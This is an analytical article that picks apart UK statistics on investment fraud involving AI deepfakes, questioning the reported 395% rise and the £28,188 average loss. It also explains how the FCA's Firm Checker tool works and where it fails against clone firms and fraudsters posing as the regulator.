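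A search for "AI" would also find reports from people who had paid for a supposed AI trading bot. These victims mention AI because the fraudsters claimed to sell it, whether or not the fraudsters used any themselves.

Analysts who read the reports could leave out the trading bots and include the fake video, but reading takes far longer than searching. When asked for incidents mentioning terms such as "deepfake" and "AI-generated", Police Scotland could not run a full keyword search on its incident system, so staff would have had to go through the records one by one. Police Scotland does not handle Report Fraud's data, but the City of London Police face the same choice between searching and reading on a larger scale. They probably searched for keywords and then read the reports they found, because nobody could read all 300,000 and a search alone cannot show whether a victim thought AI was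 "a factor".

### Investment fraud or all fraud?

In the text printed by Actuarial Post, the FCA described the figures of 193 and 956 as reports of investment fraud that "mention suspected use of AI". On the Report Fraud website, the police counted all reports "where victims identified AI as a factor", and investment fraud was the largest group.

An earlier description of the reports Action Fraud was receiving supports the wider count. *Cyber security*, a page by the accountancy body ACCA relaying an update from the National Cyber Security Centre, listed impersonation scams and online sexual blackmail as well as investment fraud among the crimes in reports about deepfakes.

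The police wording is therefore safer to use, but it leaves the number of investment frauds unknown. The largest group could make up 90% of the reports or, if there were several other groups, less than half.

The rise for investment fraud alone could also be well above or below 395%, because investment fraud may have made up a different share of the reports in each year. If it made up 50% of the 193 reports and 70% of the 956, investment fraud reports mentioning AI would have risen from about 97 to 669, or by 593%. If the shares were reversed, they would have risen from about 135 to 478, or by 254%.

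The two descriptions also differ in how sure the victims were, since "identified" suggests that they knew and "suspected" allows for a guess. In the sentence after the counts, the police went further and referred to losses from "AI-enabled crime", which treats the victims' belief as fact.

### From more reports to more scams

Investment Week turned the police counts into the headline claim that "AI investment scams rise nearly 400%". The FCA was more careful about the number but also put "as AI scams rise" in its title. For the headline to be correct, all of the following would have to be true:

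- Investment fraud made up the same share of the AI reports in both years.
- The police collected and counted the reports in the same way in both years.
- Victims who mentioned AI were right about it equally often.
- Victims of AI scams were no more likely to report them, or to mention AI when they did, in the second year than in the first.

The first condition is unconfirmed, and the second is doubtful because the reporting service changed. The last two depend on what victims know and believe about AI, which can be written as an equation:

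reports mentioning AI = (reported AI frauds × share whose victims mention AI) + (other reported frauds × share whose victims wrongly mention AI)

If nobody mentioned AI wrongly, the second part would be zero, and the growth in reported AI frauds would depend only on how the share of victims who mention AI had changed. The table gives the growth for several possible changes, all of which fit the police counts equally well.

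| Share of AI fraud victims who mention AI | Rise in reported AI frauds |
|---|---|
| Falls by a quarter | 560% |
| Stays the same | 395% |
| Doubles | 148% |
| Triples | 65% |
| Rises to 3.8 times its earlier level | About 30% |
| Rises to five times its earlier level | None |

The top row accounts for the improvement in AI fakes. If victims found the fakes harder to recognise in the second year, the number of AI frauds grew faster than the number of reports that mention AI.

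### More fraud reports overall

Some of the rise would have happened even if AI's part in fraud had not changed, because more people reported fraud. According to Report Fraud, 34,673 people reported investment fraud in 2025, 31% more than in 2024. If reports mentioning AI had grown at that rate, they would have risen from 193 to about 253. That increase accounts for about 60 of the 763 additional reports, or 8%.

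The 31% is slightly uncertain. The police's original count for 2024 was 25,843, and 34,673 is 34% more than that. They may have since revised the 2024 total upwards, for example by reclassifying some reports. Using 34% only changes the result from 253 reports to 259.

Both calculations compare calendar years, while the AI counts cover financial years. Both also apply the growth in investment fraud to a count that includes other crimes. Fraud as a whole seems to have grown more slowly. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026) gave figures from UK Finance, the banking trade body, whose members saw reported cases rise by 11% in 2025 to more than 4 million. At that rate, 193 would have become 214. The banks' losses from investment fraud rose by 40%, but even that rate would take 193 only to 270.

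The Crime Survey for England and Wales is a further check because it asks people about crimes they have experienced, including those they didn't report to the police. For the year to March 2026, the same period as the 956 reports, ONS used the survey to estimate 9.6 million incidents of crime, with no statistically significant change. Fraud makes up roughly four in ten of these incidents, so it cannot have grown several times over without raising the total.

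Overall growth in investment fraud reports therefore explains only a small part of the rise. Reports mentioning AI grew by a factor of 4.95, while investment fraud reports grew by a factor of 1.31. There were about 3.8 times as many reports mentioning AI as there would have been if they had grown at the same rate as investment fraud reports.

Reports can also come months after the fraud, because victims can take that long to realise what has happened. According to the police, reports in 2025 climbed from March and peaked in July and September, when many people review their investments. Someone who paid a fraudster in January 2025 and found out in July would be in the 2025/26 count, although the fraud took place in 2024/25.

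### More victims who recognise or suspect AI

Greater awareness could explain much more of the rise than the general growth in reporting does. If AI frauds grew only as fast as investment fraud reports, victims of AI fraud must have become 3.8 times as likely to mention AI. For example, if 10% of them mentioned it in 2024/25, 38% must have done so a year later. The share cannot exceed 100%, so if more than about 26% already mentioned AI in the first year, greater awareness and the general growth in reporting cannot explain the whole rise.

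The starting share was probably low. The City of London Police examined 537 reports from 2024 in which fraudsters impersonated public figures, nearly three times as many as all the reports that mentioned AI in 2024/25. Some of those fraudsters will have used ordinary photographs and invented quotations. But deepfakes of celebrities were already common, and many people who saw one evidently told the police about the celebrity without mentioning AI.

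A Surrey Police leaflet (2025) warning residents about cloned voices and deepfake videos provides similar evidence. It cited an August 2024 survey for Starling Bank in which 28% of UK adults, or about 15 million people, thought they had been the target of an AI voice cloning scam in the past year. Most of them presumably lost nothing and had little reason to contact the police, and many may have been wrong. But millions of people already suspected AI when only 193 reports a year mentioned it, so a very small change in how many of them reported a fraud, or in what they wrote, could have multiplied the count.

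Surrey Police published the leaflet in November 2025, during the second of the two years. Local warnings like this teach people what a deepfake is, and some victims will have recognised their own experience in them. The victim in the police's example similarly learned about the AI from warnings about the celebrity video, which they came across only after investing.

People who learn to suspect AI will also suspect it where there was none. Because so few reports mention AI, even rare mistakes could add a lot to the total. Suppose that one in 1,000 investment fraud victims wrongly mentioned AI in 2024, and one in 100 did in 2025. With about 26,000 reports in the first year and 35,000 in the second, mistaken mentions would have risen from 26 to about 350. This rise would account for more than 40% of the increase in reports that mention AI.

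Senior police figures warned the London Assembly in March 2026 that AI was keeping criminals a step ahead of public awareness, according to EC1 Echo's *Londoners disproportionately targeted by online fraudsters*. But victims can become more aware of AI even while criminals stay ahead of them, and a victim who first suspects AI when reporting the fraud, perhaps months after the payment, can still mention it in the report.

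Awareness may rise further. The London Assembly's *Police and Crime Committee Letter on Online Fraud* called for a campaign modelled on public health messaging, with guidance on how to identify fraud that uses AI and deepfakes. The committee wrote in June 2026, too late to affect the 956. If the mayor agrees to the campaign and it works, reports mentioning AI will rise in London even if criminals use AI no more than before.

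### The move from Action Fraud to Report Fraud

The reporting service changed in December 2025, about eight months into the second year. The new service, Report Fraud, launched with the promise of a "clear and simple reporting process" and a fuller picture of fraud for the police. The police also replaced the system they use to analyse reports. Either change could have increased the number of reports that mention AI, because victims may have given more detail or the police may have found it more easily.

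Before the switch, the Office for Statistics Regulation, which checks the quality of official statistics, found gaps in how the City of London Police checked the quality of Action Fraud data. It also expected the new system to significantly affect how the police record fraud.

After the switch from Action Fraud to Report Fraud, ONS left police-recorded fraud and cyber crime out of one of its crime bulletins so that the police could concentrate on aligning the old and new data. The comparison between 193 and 956 spans the same switch, but neither the FCA's release nor the police statement warned readers about it.

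Even so, the new service is unlikely to explain most of the rise. Suppose AI reports had grown only in line with investment fraud until December. At 253 a year, or about 21 a month, Action Fraud would have received about 169 in its eight months. Report Fraud would then have had to receive the other 787 in just under four months, or around 200 a month. Reports are unlikely to have jumped ninefold overnight unless the new form asked every victim about AI.

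The switch accounts for even less of the 31% rise in investment fraud reports, because Action Fraud was still taking reports for the first 11 months of 2025, including July and September, when they peaked.

The police published both years' AI counts together in their first annual assessment, so the same analysts may have produced them at the same time and by the same method. A shared method would remove one source of inconsistency, but it would not correct for differences in what the two services asked victims, because analysts can find only what victims wrote or told a call handler.

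Monthly counts would largely show how much the new service contributed to the rise. A steady climb from April 2025 would mean that it made little difference, while a sudden jump in December would suggest that it made a lot. The police could also reread a random sample of reports from each year and count those that describe a video of a public figure recommending an investment, whether or not the victim mentions AI. This count would depend much less on what victims know about deepfakes.

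### The AI frauds missing from the count

All these explanations are reasons to think that AI fraud grew by less than 395%, but the number of AI frauds is probably far higher than 956.

Victims often cannot tell that criminals used AI. They might notice something odd about a video, but there is little for them to notice when a fraudster uses a chatbot to write messages or builds a fake trading website with AI. Investigators might find evidence of AI use later, but the police took these counts from what victims said.

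Most fraud victims also never contact the national reporting service. EC1 Echo reported four million fraud incidents in England and Wales in the year to September 2025. Action Fraud's 299,046 offences, from a year that ended six months earlier, equal about one for every 13 of those incidents. Many of the rest are card frauds that people report only to their bank. Investment fraud victims, who tend to lose much more, probably go to the police more often, so multiplying 956 by 13 would give a poor estimate of the true number.

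Banks and other firms also report fraud, and they sent in many more reports than the public did. In the year to March 2025, the fraud prevention body Cifas referred 381,709 and UK Finance 545,023, according to the ONS. The police based their annual assessment on victims' reports, so the 956 would not include an AI fraud that a bank detected but the customer never reported.

Under-reporting affects the growth rate only if the share of AI frauds that lead to a report mentioning AI changes. If that share were one in 20 in both years, the true numbers would be 20 times higher and the rise would still be 395%. But awareness of AI and the service that collects the reports both changed, so the share may have changed too.

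There is good evidence besides the victims' reports that AI fraud has actually increased. The National Assessment Centre, which had access to its own intelligence as well as published sources, found that criminals were increasingly using generative AI. ACCA's page shows that Action Fraud was already receiving growing numbers of reports about deepfakes by January 2024, before either of the two years compared. The most likely explanation for the rise is that fraudsters used AI more and victims also became more likely to mention it, but the published figures do not show how much each contributed.

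### How large 956 is

The 956 reports equal about 2.8% of the 34,673 reports of investment fraud in 2025. Since some of the 956 concerned other crimes, the share of investment fraud reports that mention AI was probably lower. If half of the 956 were investment fraud, the share would be about 1.4%. The periods differ by three months, but only a sharp fall in investment fraud reports in early 2026 would change these percentages much.

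For the previous year, the same calculation (193 reports divided by the 25,843 from 2024) gives 0.7%. In both years, at least 97% of people who reported investment fraud appear not to have mentioned AI.

Reports mentioning AI also cannot account for much of the growth in investment fraud reports. Investment fraud reports grew by more than 8,000 between 2024 and 2025, while reports mentioning AI grew by 763 between the two financial years. Even if all 763 had been investment frauds that could not have happened without AI, they would be less than a tenth of the increase. Frauds in which the victim did not notice the AI could raise that share, but nobody has counted them.

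### The FBI's figures for 2025

In 2025, the American public sent the FBI 22,364 complaints about online crime that mentioned AI. That is about 65 complaints per million people, compared with 15 per million in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in 2025/26.

The FBI also calculated that complaints mentioning AI accounted for $632 million of the about $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud, or a little over 7%. The British police did not give an equivalent figure in their statement. Victims in Britain who mentioned AI lost £9.6 million to fraud of all kinds, equal to only about 1% of the £879.8 million lost to investment fraud in 2025.

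American fraudsters may use AI more, or target richer victims when they do. The gap could also come from how the two countries collect and sort reports. A form that prompts people to mention AI, or a broader set of search terms, could easily produce several times as many matches from the same frauds.

American coverage treated the figures much as the British trade press had. Chowdhury (2026), in *AI investment scams cost Americans $632 million*, presented the losses as the cost of AI scams, although the FBI's figure also depends on which victims mentioned AI. It could include victims who wrongly believed AI was involved, and it leaves out those who never knew that AI was used to deceive them.

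## The £28,188 average loss

The £28,188 is the average loss of investment fraud victims in 2025/26, whether or not AI was involved, and probably comes from police reports rather than the FCA's survey. It is almost certainly a mean (total losses divided by the number of victims), and a few very large losses can pull a mean far above what most victims lose. Professional Adviser changed the FCA's "average" to what "the average victim" lost, which suggests that victims typically lost nearly £30,000, but the figure doesn't support that.

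### Mean and median

If nine victims lose £5,000 each and a tenth loses £237,000, they lose £282,000 in total. The mean loss is £28,200, almost the same as the FCA's figure, but no victim loses close to that amount. The median, which is the middle amount when the losses are in order, is £5,000.

Ten victims who lost £28,200 each would have the same mean loss, and their median would be £28,200 too. The FCA did not publish a median, so readers cannot tell from its release which group real victims resemble more.

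They are probably closer to the first group. The City of London Police suggested in a 2024 statement that fraudsters may ask for a small first payment to "prove" that an investment is genuine. Victims who stop there lose little, but those who carry on can lose their savings. Among the Which? cases, Kate lost £200, Karen lost £2,350 and the man who took out loans lost more than £162,000. Their mean loss is about £55,000 and their median is £2,350. Three cases picked by journalists cannot represent all victims, but they show how widely losses vary.

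American data show the same pattern on a much larger scale. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Fraud and Scams* states that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received 2.6 million fraud reports in 2024, with losses of $12.5 billion. The median loss was roughly $500 among reports with a loss. According to the FTC (2025), 38% of people who reported fraud had lost money, or about 990,000 people, so their mean loss was about $12,700, around 25 times the median. The gap may be smaller for investment fraud alone, because the FTC's total includes many minor frauds.

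A single large loss can noticeably raise even a national average. The City of London Police received 30,130 investment fraud reports from January 2023 to January 2024, including one of an £11.9 million loss. That loss added about £395 to the mean. It would have changed the median by a few pounds at most.

The effect is far stronger in a small area. Northamptonshire Police (2026) counted 353 investment fraud reports in the county in 2025, with losses of more than £5.2 million, or about £14,700 each. One loss of £11.9 million would have added nearly £34,000 to the county's average. Northamptonshire's average is well below the national one, but this may be because the county had fewer very large cases, not because its residents were better at limiting their losses.

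The mean is still the right figure for estimating the total cost of investment fraud, because multiplying it by the number of victims gives their combined losses. The median shows what a typical victim loses.

### Which reports are in the average

The mean also depends on which reports the police include in the calculation. Some people report a fraud they spotted before paying, and counting those reports lowers the mean without changing the total lost.

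The City of London Police gave an average loss of £25,110 for January 2023 to January 2024. But total losses were £612.2 million across 30,130 reports, or about £20,300 per report. To get £25,110, the police must have divided by about 24,400 reports, or 81% of the total.

The other 19% were probably reports without a loss. A monthly City of London Police update on fraud and cyber crime distinguished "crime" reports, in which the victim lost something, from "information" reports about frauds that could have happened but did not. Its loss totals covered only crime reports with verified losses, so some of the 19% may have been reports with a loss that the police had not verified.

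The table compares the averages the police published with the result of dividing total losses by all reports.

| Period | Total losses | Reports | Losses divided by all reports | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to January 2024 | £612.2 million | 30,130 | £20,300 | £25,110 |
| 2024 | £649.1 million | 25,843 | £25,100 | None in the police statement |
| 2025 | £879.8 million | 34,673 | £25,400 | £25,612 |

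For 2025, the two averages are almost the same. The City of London Police must have divided the losses by about 34,350 reports, 99% of the 34,673 total. Either nearly everyone who reported investment fraud that year had lost money, or the police had already removed most reports without a loss from that total.

The published averages rose by only 2% between the first period and 2025, from £25,110 to £25,612. Dividing total losses by all reports in both periods gives a rise of 25%. The 2% is the fairer comparison if the 34,673 figure already excludes reports without a loss; otherwise, the 25% is.

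The FCA did not explain how the £28,188 average was calculated. It said that "victims lost" this amount on average, which suggests that the figure excludes reports without a loss. If such reports made up 19% of the total, as they may have in 2023, the average across all reports would be about £22,800.

Another uncertainty is how victims work out their losses. Someone who paid £10,000 into a fake trading platform and saw a balance of £40,000 might report either amount, although the extra £30,000 never existed. Verification should catch some of these errors, but the police updates do not describe the process.

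### Why the figure is higher than for calendar 2025

The average loss of £28,188 for 2025/26 is £2,576 (10%) higher than the £25,612 for calendar 2025. Both periods include April to December 2025. If the police used the same method for both figures and did not revise their data, the difference comes entirely from replacing January to March 2025 with January to March 2026.

If the number of reports was the same in every quarter, the average loss in early 2026 must have been about £10,300 higher than in early 2025. Raising the mean by £2,576 across 35,000 reports requires about £90 million in additional losses, equivalent to about eight cases as large as the £11.9 million one.

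A change in method could have the same effect. Leaving out 9% of reports because they had no loss would raise the average from £25,612 to about £28,200, even if no victim lost more than before. Report Fraud may also record or check losses differently from Action Fraud. The 10% difference is therefore weak evidence that investment fraud losses per victim rose.

### Losses in reports that mention AI

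Report Fraud put losses in reports mentioning AI at £1.2 million in 2024/25 and £9.6 million in 2025/26, which works out at about £6,200 per report in the first year and £10,000 in the second.

Losses therefore grew eightfold, mostly because there were five times as many reports. The average loss also rose by about 60%, but a few very large losses could explain that. If the average had stayed at £6,200, losses across the 956 reports would have totalled about £5.9 million. The other £3.7 million could have come from four people who lost a little over £900,000 each.

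If people who mentioned AI had lost £28,188 on average, their losses would have totalled about £27 million, nearly three times the £9.6 million they reported.

The average is lower partly because the 956 reports include other kinds of fraud, which usually cost victims less. The City of London Police update gave verified losses of £134 million in one December, when there were apparently 29,101 crime reports of all kinds, or about £4,600 per report. The following month's update gave almost the same average, from £150 million and 32,625 reports. The £10,000 average for reports mentioning AI falls between this general average and the one for investment fraud, as it would for a mixture of investment fraud and frauds with smaller losses.

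But the mixture may not explain the whole gap. If investment fraud victims who mentioned AI lost £28,188 each on average, there could be at most about 341 of them, or 36% of the 956 reports, even if the other victims lost none of the £9.6 million. That is possible, since the police said only that investment fraud was the largest group. If it accounted for 70% of the reports, and the other victims lost £1,000 each on average, investment fraud victims who mentioned AI would have lost about £13,900 each.

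Some of these people may have lost nothing, because a person who realises that a video of Martin Lewis is fake before sending any money can still report the attempt. If a third of the 956 reports involved no loss, the remaining victims lost about £15,100 on average. Recognising the AI partway through could also reduce losses, because the victim would probably stop paying. Kate's £17,000 payment did not go through, for example, so a report from her would add only £200 to the total.

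Missing amounts would lower the average too. A report that mentions AI may still count among the 956 even if the victim leaves the loss blank or gives an amount the police cannot verify.

Age could also affect the average. The City of London Police found that investment fraud losses rise with the victim's age. In the FCA's survey, under-35s were much more likely than adults as a whole to believe they had seen an AI promotion. If younger victims are also more likely to mention AI when they report a fraud, the average will be lower because younger victims have less money to lose.

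Investment fraud in which criminals impersonate public figures is a closer comparison, because victims who mention AI often describe fake celebrity endorsements. The City of London Police said this type of fraud cost victims more than £10 million in 2024. If those losses belong to the 537 impersonation reports in the same statement, the average was about £18,600. That is below the £25,100 average for all investment fraud that year, but about three times the £6,200 average for reports mentioning AI in 2024/25.

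In the United States, complaints that mention AI had a higher average loss than complaints in general. The National CIO Review's *FBI Cybercrime Report Reveals $20.8 Billion Lost in 2025* gives total losses of $893 million across the 22,364 complaints that mention AI, or about $39,900 each. Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site, gives a lower average of $38,500 for people aged 60 and over, the age group with the highest average loss. This does not mean that AI made the frauds more costly, because investment fraud accounted for about 70% of the AI losses and tends to involve large sums.

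The British figures also do not show whether AI makes losses larger or smaller. A fair test would compare similar victims of the same kind of fraud and identify AI use without relying on victims to notice it.

Reports mentioning AI had little effect on the £28,188 average. If there were 35,000 investment fraud reports in 2025/26, including all 956 that mentioned AI, removing those 956 would raise the average by about £500.

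### The banks' lower average

Banks report a much smaller average loss than the police do. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) recorded 14,893 investment scam cases in 2025, with losses of £221.5 million, or about £14,900 per case. In her Which? article, Lipson described the same average as "more than £14,800".

The table shows the main differences between the two sets of figures. The police average is total losses divided by all reports.

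| | Police, 2025 | UK Finance, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one | A report from a victim | An account that lost money |
| Payments covered | Any that the victim reports | Bank transfers that the victim authorised |
| Who supplies the data | Victims in England, Wales and Northern Ireland | Member firms in the UK |
| Number | 34,673 | 14,893 |
| Total losses | £879.8 million | £221.5 million |
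| Average | About £25,400 | About £14,900 |

UK Finance counts accounts rather than people. Someone who sends a fraudster £15,000 from each of two banks appears as two cases of £15,000, but would probably make one police report of a £30,000 loss. This lowers the banks' average, though it is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. If most victims had paid from several accounts, UK Finance should have had more cases than the police had reports, but it had fewer than half as many.

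Coverage probably matters more. UK Finance's investment scam figures include transfers within the UK and abroad, but leave out card payments and cash. They also cover only the 35 firms that supply data, which include most of the big high street banks but not Revolut or any cryptocurrency exchange. If a victim moves money from a bank to an exchange and then sends cryptocurrency to a fraudster, the police can record the full loss the victim reports, but the banks' figures may miss some or all of it. This could affect a large share of cases, since the City of London Police found that 66% of investment fraud reports in 2024 involved cryptocurrency.

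UK Finance counts a case only if the customer lost money, so failed attempts cannot explain why its average is lower. If the police figures include some reports without a loss, removing them would widen the gap.

Even within the banks' figures, a small number of large losses raises the mean. UK Finance recorded 290 cases involving business and other non-personal accounts, which made up 2% of cases but 8% of losses. The average loss in these cases was about £61,000, compared with about £14,000 for personal accounts. The typical personal customer may have lost less than £14,000, because that figure is also a mean and large losses can raise it too.

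The gross figure of £221.5 million includes money victims later got back. Refunds and recovered payments came to £106.5 million, or 48% of losses, which leaves a net loss of about £7,700 a case. The FCA did not say whether the £28,188 takes account of refunds. It probably does not, because people often contact the police before their bank has decided whether to reimburse them.

Both sources suggest that average losses rose before the big increase in reports mentioning AI. The banks' average rose 27%, from about £10,500 in 2023 to £13,400 in 2024. Over nearly the same period, the average loss across all police reports rose 24%. From 2024 to 2025, the banks' average rose another 11%, while the police average rose only 1%. As with the police reports, some losses in the banks' figures date from earlier years, because UK Finance records a scam only when a bank confirms it.

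## Confidence in spotting scams and checking the firm

The FCA also asked people how well they thought they could recognise AI scams, and whether they would look up a firm before investing. The table gives the answers Actuarial Post printed, with a dash where its text has no figure.

| Answer | All adults | Under-35s | Over-65s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could identify an investment scam that used AI | 62% | 74% | – |
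| Could tell whether AI had generated or altered a recording of a well-known person | 49% | – | – |
| Would check that a firm is FCA-authorised before investing | – | 38% | 73% |

Under-35s make up about 28% of adults, so the first row implies that about 57% of people aged 35 and over think they could identify an AI scam. The age gap in confidence is about 17 points. The gap in checking is 35 points, but that is between only the youngest and oldest groups.

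The FCA took the drop from 62% to 49% to mean that people are less confident when a well-known person is involved. But the two questions also cover different skills. Someone can identify a scam that used AI without noticing the AI, for example because the advert guarantees a high return. They have to judge the recording itself to say whether AI altered it. People may have been less confident because that task is harder, whoever appears in the clip. The FCA could have isolated the effect of fame by asking the same question about a recording of a stranger.

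### Confidence, ability and behaviour

Confidence is how well people think they would do, ability is how well they actually do, and behaviour is what they do when their own money is at stake. The published answers cover confidence and, on checking the firm, what people say they would do. None comes from a test of skill, so they are not evidence that anyone is overconfident, including the 62% who say they could identify an AI scam.

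Public First's experiment does not settle this. Its participants judged five in eight adverts (62.5%) correctly on average, but that is a share of adverts, while the FCA's 62% is a share of people. Everyone might have scored five out of eight, or a quarter of participants might have scored eight while the rest guessed and averaged four. In the second case, people in the top quarter would have good reason to be confident.

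To measure overconfidence, the FCA could show each respondent 20 promotions, some genuine and some fraudulent, and ask after each one whether it is a scam and how sure they are. A person who is 80% sure on average but gets only 12 right (60%) is overconfident by 20 points. The test needs genuine promotions because someone who called everything a scam would catch every fraud. One person's score is imprecise, since about one in eight people who guessed throughout would get at least 13 right, but averages for large groups would be reliable. Those averages might also reverse the survey's impression. If under-35s were 75% sure and 75% right, while over-65s were 60% sure and 50% right, only the older group would be overconfident.

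The figures for checking are weak evidence about behaviour. People may say they would check because it is the responsible answer. In *Emil the Seal hijacks Waterloo station to warn commuters about investment scams*, a release about a publicity stunt for Firm Checker, the FCA itself argued from the number of people losing money that many still skip the check. About 700,000 adults experienced an investment fraud or scam in the year to May 2024. That is only 1.3% of adults, so the total could be that high even if nearly everyone else checked, and some of the victims may have checked too.

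Kate, for example, asked why KnightPips was not registered with the FCA but accepted the excuse about US dollars. A survey could count her as someone who checks firms, but checking protects people only if they decide not to invest when a firm fails the check.

The FCA described how confident and exposed under-35s are, then wrote "Despite this" before giving the 38% who would check the firm. This could suggest that young people skip the check because they trust their own judgement, but the published percentages cannot confirm it. If 74% of under-35s are confident and 62% would not check, the share in both groups could be anything from 36% to 62%. It would be about 46% if confidence and checking were unrelated.

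Some under-35s may never have invested, and may not know that financial firms need authorisation. Others may use only a well-known app and see no reason to look it up. Haste could also matter. FX News Group's *FCA survey finds two-thirds of young investors make important decisions* reported that two-thirds of investors aged 18 to 40 make important decisions within hours. A Firm Checker search takes minutes, but people in a hurry are less likely to think of it.

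### "The most confident and the most exposed"

The FCA's two descriptions of under-35s may overlap. People who think they are good at spotting AI are probably also more likely to think they have spotted some, so part of the 56% who believe they have seen an AI promotion could reflect the same self-assurance as the 74%.

Under-35s may also see more of these promotions. FX News Group reports that 43% of the young investors used social media as their main research tool, and fake celebrity adverts circulate widely there. But the survey left out people over 40, and young investors are not typical of everyone their age.

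Another possibility is that under-35s see no more AI promotions than older people but recognise more of them because they know the technology better. International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions* reported figures from the fund manager Fidelity International showing that 36% of UK retail investors aged 18 to 34 used AI to support their investment choices, compared with 29% of those aged 35 to 54 and 5% of over-55s. Regular users may notice flat phrasing in AI-written text or odd details in AI-generated pictures.

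Greater exposure is still more likely to be the main cause of the age gap. Familiarity could also lead people to blame AI for handmade adverts, and the Fidelity figures fit that explanation equally well, but such mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Researchers could measure exposure directly by recording which adverts appear on the phones of volunteers of different ages. They could then test the same volunteers on adverts of known origin to distinguish recognition from false suspicion.

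### Why older people report more investment fraud

According to the City of London Police, people over 60 were the most likely to report investment fraud in 2025, partly because older people are more likely to have large savings or pension pots. The pattern does not contradict the FCA's finding about under-35s, because someone who sees a promotion will report fraud to the police only if they respond, have money to send, send it and realise what happened, and then decide to make a report.

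Suppose 560 out of 1,000 under-35s see a fraudulent promotion and 1% of those who see it lose money. That makes about six victims. If only 240 out of 1,000 over-60s see one but 4% of those lose money, there are about ten. The 1% and 4% are invented, but they show that a modest difference in the share who lose money can outweigh a large difference in the share who see the promotion.

The police figures also cover all investment fraud, including frauds that begin with a phone call and involve no AI. The police did not publish a count by age, so "most likely" could mean that over-60s made the most reports in total or the most per person. Older victims may also be more willing to go to the police, particularly if they have lost a pension.

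Over-65s are the age group keenest on checking firms, but they also report a lot of fraud. They have more money to invest and fraudsters may target them more, so they could lose more than younger people even if checking does a lot to reduce their losses.

### How Firm Checker works

The tool is a simplified version of the Financial Services Register, the FCA's full record of the firms it authorises or registers. Using it properly involves these steps:

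1. Type in the address of the FCA's website. The FCA warns against following links in emails or on a company's own site, because they could be part of the scam.
2. Search for the firm by name. Which?'s *FCA launches new Firm Checker tool to fight scams* says that a website, postcode, company number or firm reference number (the FCA's identifier for each firm) can help to narrow the results.
3. Choose the right entry. When Which? searched for HSBC, 16 firms came up, five of them marked as unauthorised.
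4. Select the product or service on offer. As FIN's *FCA launches “Firm Checker”* (2025) explains, the tool then shows whether the firm has permission for it and which other services the firm may provide.
5. Contact the firm using the phone number or website on Firm Checker, and ask whether the offer is genuine.

Users can follow these steps without judging whether a video, voice or picture is real. Firm Checker holds information about firms, so the quality of a deepfake does not affect the result. KnightPips would still have been unauthorised however convincing its imitation of Farage was. The tool is just as useful against fraud that involves no AI, and an authorised firm that wrote its advert with a chatbot would still appear as authorised.

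The user has to look up the right company. If Karen had checked Crypto.com, the exchange where she opened an account, she would have learned nothing about the two men on the phone.

Users also need to know how to interpret a search that finds nothing. The FCA can list an unauthorised firm only after finding out about it, so a new fraud may be missing. The FCA published its warning about KnightPips only when Lipson was already investigating the firm for Which?, and an earlier search would presumably have found nothing. A lawful company may also be missing if the FCA does not regulate its products. Firm Checker also leaves out firms that have lost their authorisation, as the FCA's *How to check a firm or individual is authorised* (2023) explains, although the full Register still lists them with their status.

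A firm can also be registered without being authorised. These firms are not allowed to provide services that require authorisation, and their customers are unlikely to get compensation if the firm fails. A user who stops reading at the word "registered" could miss this.

Firm Checker does not show whether a firm may approve other companies' investment promotions, so anyone who wants to check an approval needs the full Register. The FCA says authorisation greatly reduces the risk of harm but does not remove it, and an investment from an authorised firm can still lose money.

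### Frauds that use a real firm's name

A clone firm is a fraudster's imitation of an authorised firm. If the victim searches for the name, Firm Checker correctly shows that the real firm is authorised, which may make the victim feel safer. Brewin Dolphin (2022), a wealth management company, warned that some fraudsters encourage people to look up the firm reference number. The lookup doesn't expose them because the number belongs to the real firm.

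Scammers can use deepfakes and cloned firms together. Lipson described a second victim who saw a fake Farage video, this time on YouTube, and was then in contact with a clone of a genuine UK firm. Anyone who checked only the firm's name would have found a real, regulated business.

The FCA's *Clone firms and individuals* (2016) says that fraudsters may copy a firm's website and change only the phone number. They may also send people to the firm's real website but communicate with them through their own number or email address. To guard against this, the FCA advises people to compare the contact details they were given with those on Firm Checker.

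Calling the number listed on Firm Checker is safer than comparing contact details. The web addresses will match if the fraudster has sent the victim to the real firm's website. Fraudsters can also make the real firm's number appear on the victim's phone when they call, a trick known as spoofing. If the victim hangs up and dials the listed number, the real firm should answer and can say whether it made the offer.

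Fraudsters sometimes claim that the details on Firm Checker are out of date. The FCA says this is unlikely because it updates the tool about every 24 hours. But firms supply their own contact details and most have to confirm them only once a year, so a number could be wrong for months despite the daily updates. Firm Checker shows whether a firm has confirmed its details, and anyone in doubt can call the FCA's helpline.

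### Frauds that use the FCA's name

Fraudsters also pose as the regulator. The FCA received 4,465 reports of such scams in the first half of 2025, a figure it announced as "almost 5,000" (FCA, 2025). In 480 of these cases, or about 11%, the victim had sent money. In all of 2024 there were 10,379 reports, and 991 people had paid. If reports had continued at the first-half rate, the 2025 total would have been about 14% lower than in 2024.

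The reports went to the FCA's own helpline, so they are separate from the police figures. The reports leave out people who ignored the fraudster and people who never discovered that the "FCA" was fake, so 11% is not the scam's success rate. Almost two-thirds of the reports came from people aged 56 or over, who make up about two-fifths of UK adults. The FCA did not say whether any of the scams used AI.

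Many of these fraudsters target people who have already lost money. In one common version, a fraudster posing as the regulator claims to have recovered funds from a cryptocurrency wallet that someone opened illegally in the victim's name. Others offer to recover money lost to a loan scam or investment fraud, then ask for a further payment.

Firm Checker is little help against this. The caller is not offering a financial product, so there is no permission to look up, and the Register does not list FCA employees. A fraudster can take a real employee's name from the FCA's website. The FCA (2021) also warns that criminals can spoof its phone numbers and copy its web pages, sometimes changing a warning so that a scam firm appears to be authorised. A victim who follows a link to such a page could think they had checked the firm.

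The FCA never asks anyone to send it money or to give a PIN or banking password. Anyone who claims to be from the FCA and asks for any of these is a fraudster, however convincing the voice. As with a clone firm, the person should hang up and ring a number they have found independently.

### Whether warnings and checks reduce losses

The FCA said when it launched Firm Checker that people who check a firm's authorisation and permissions can "significantly reduce" their chances of falling victim to fraud. This is plausible, but the announcement did not compare losses between people who checked and people who did not.

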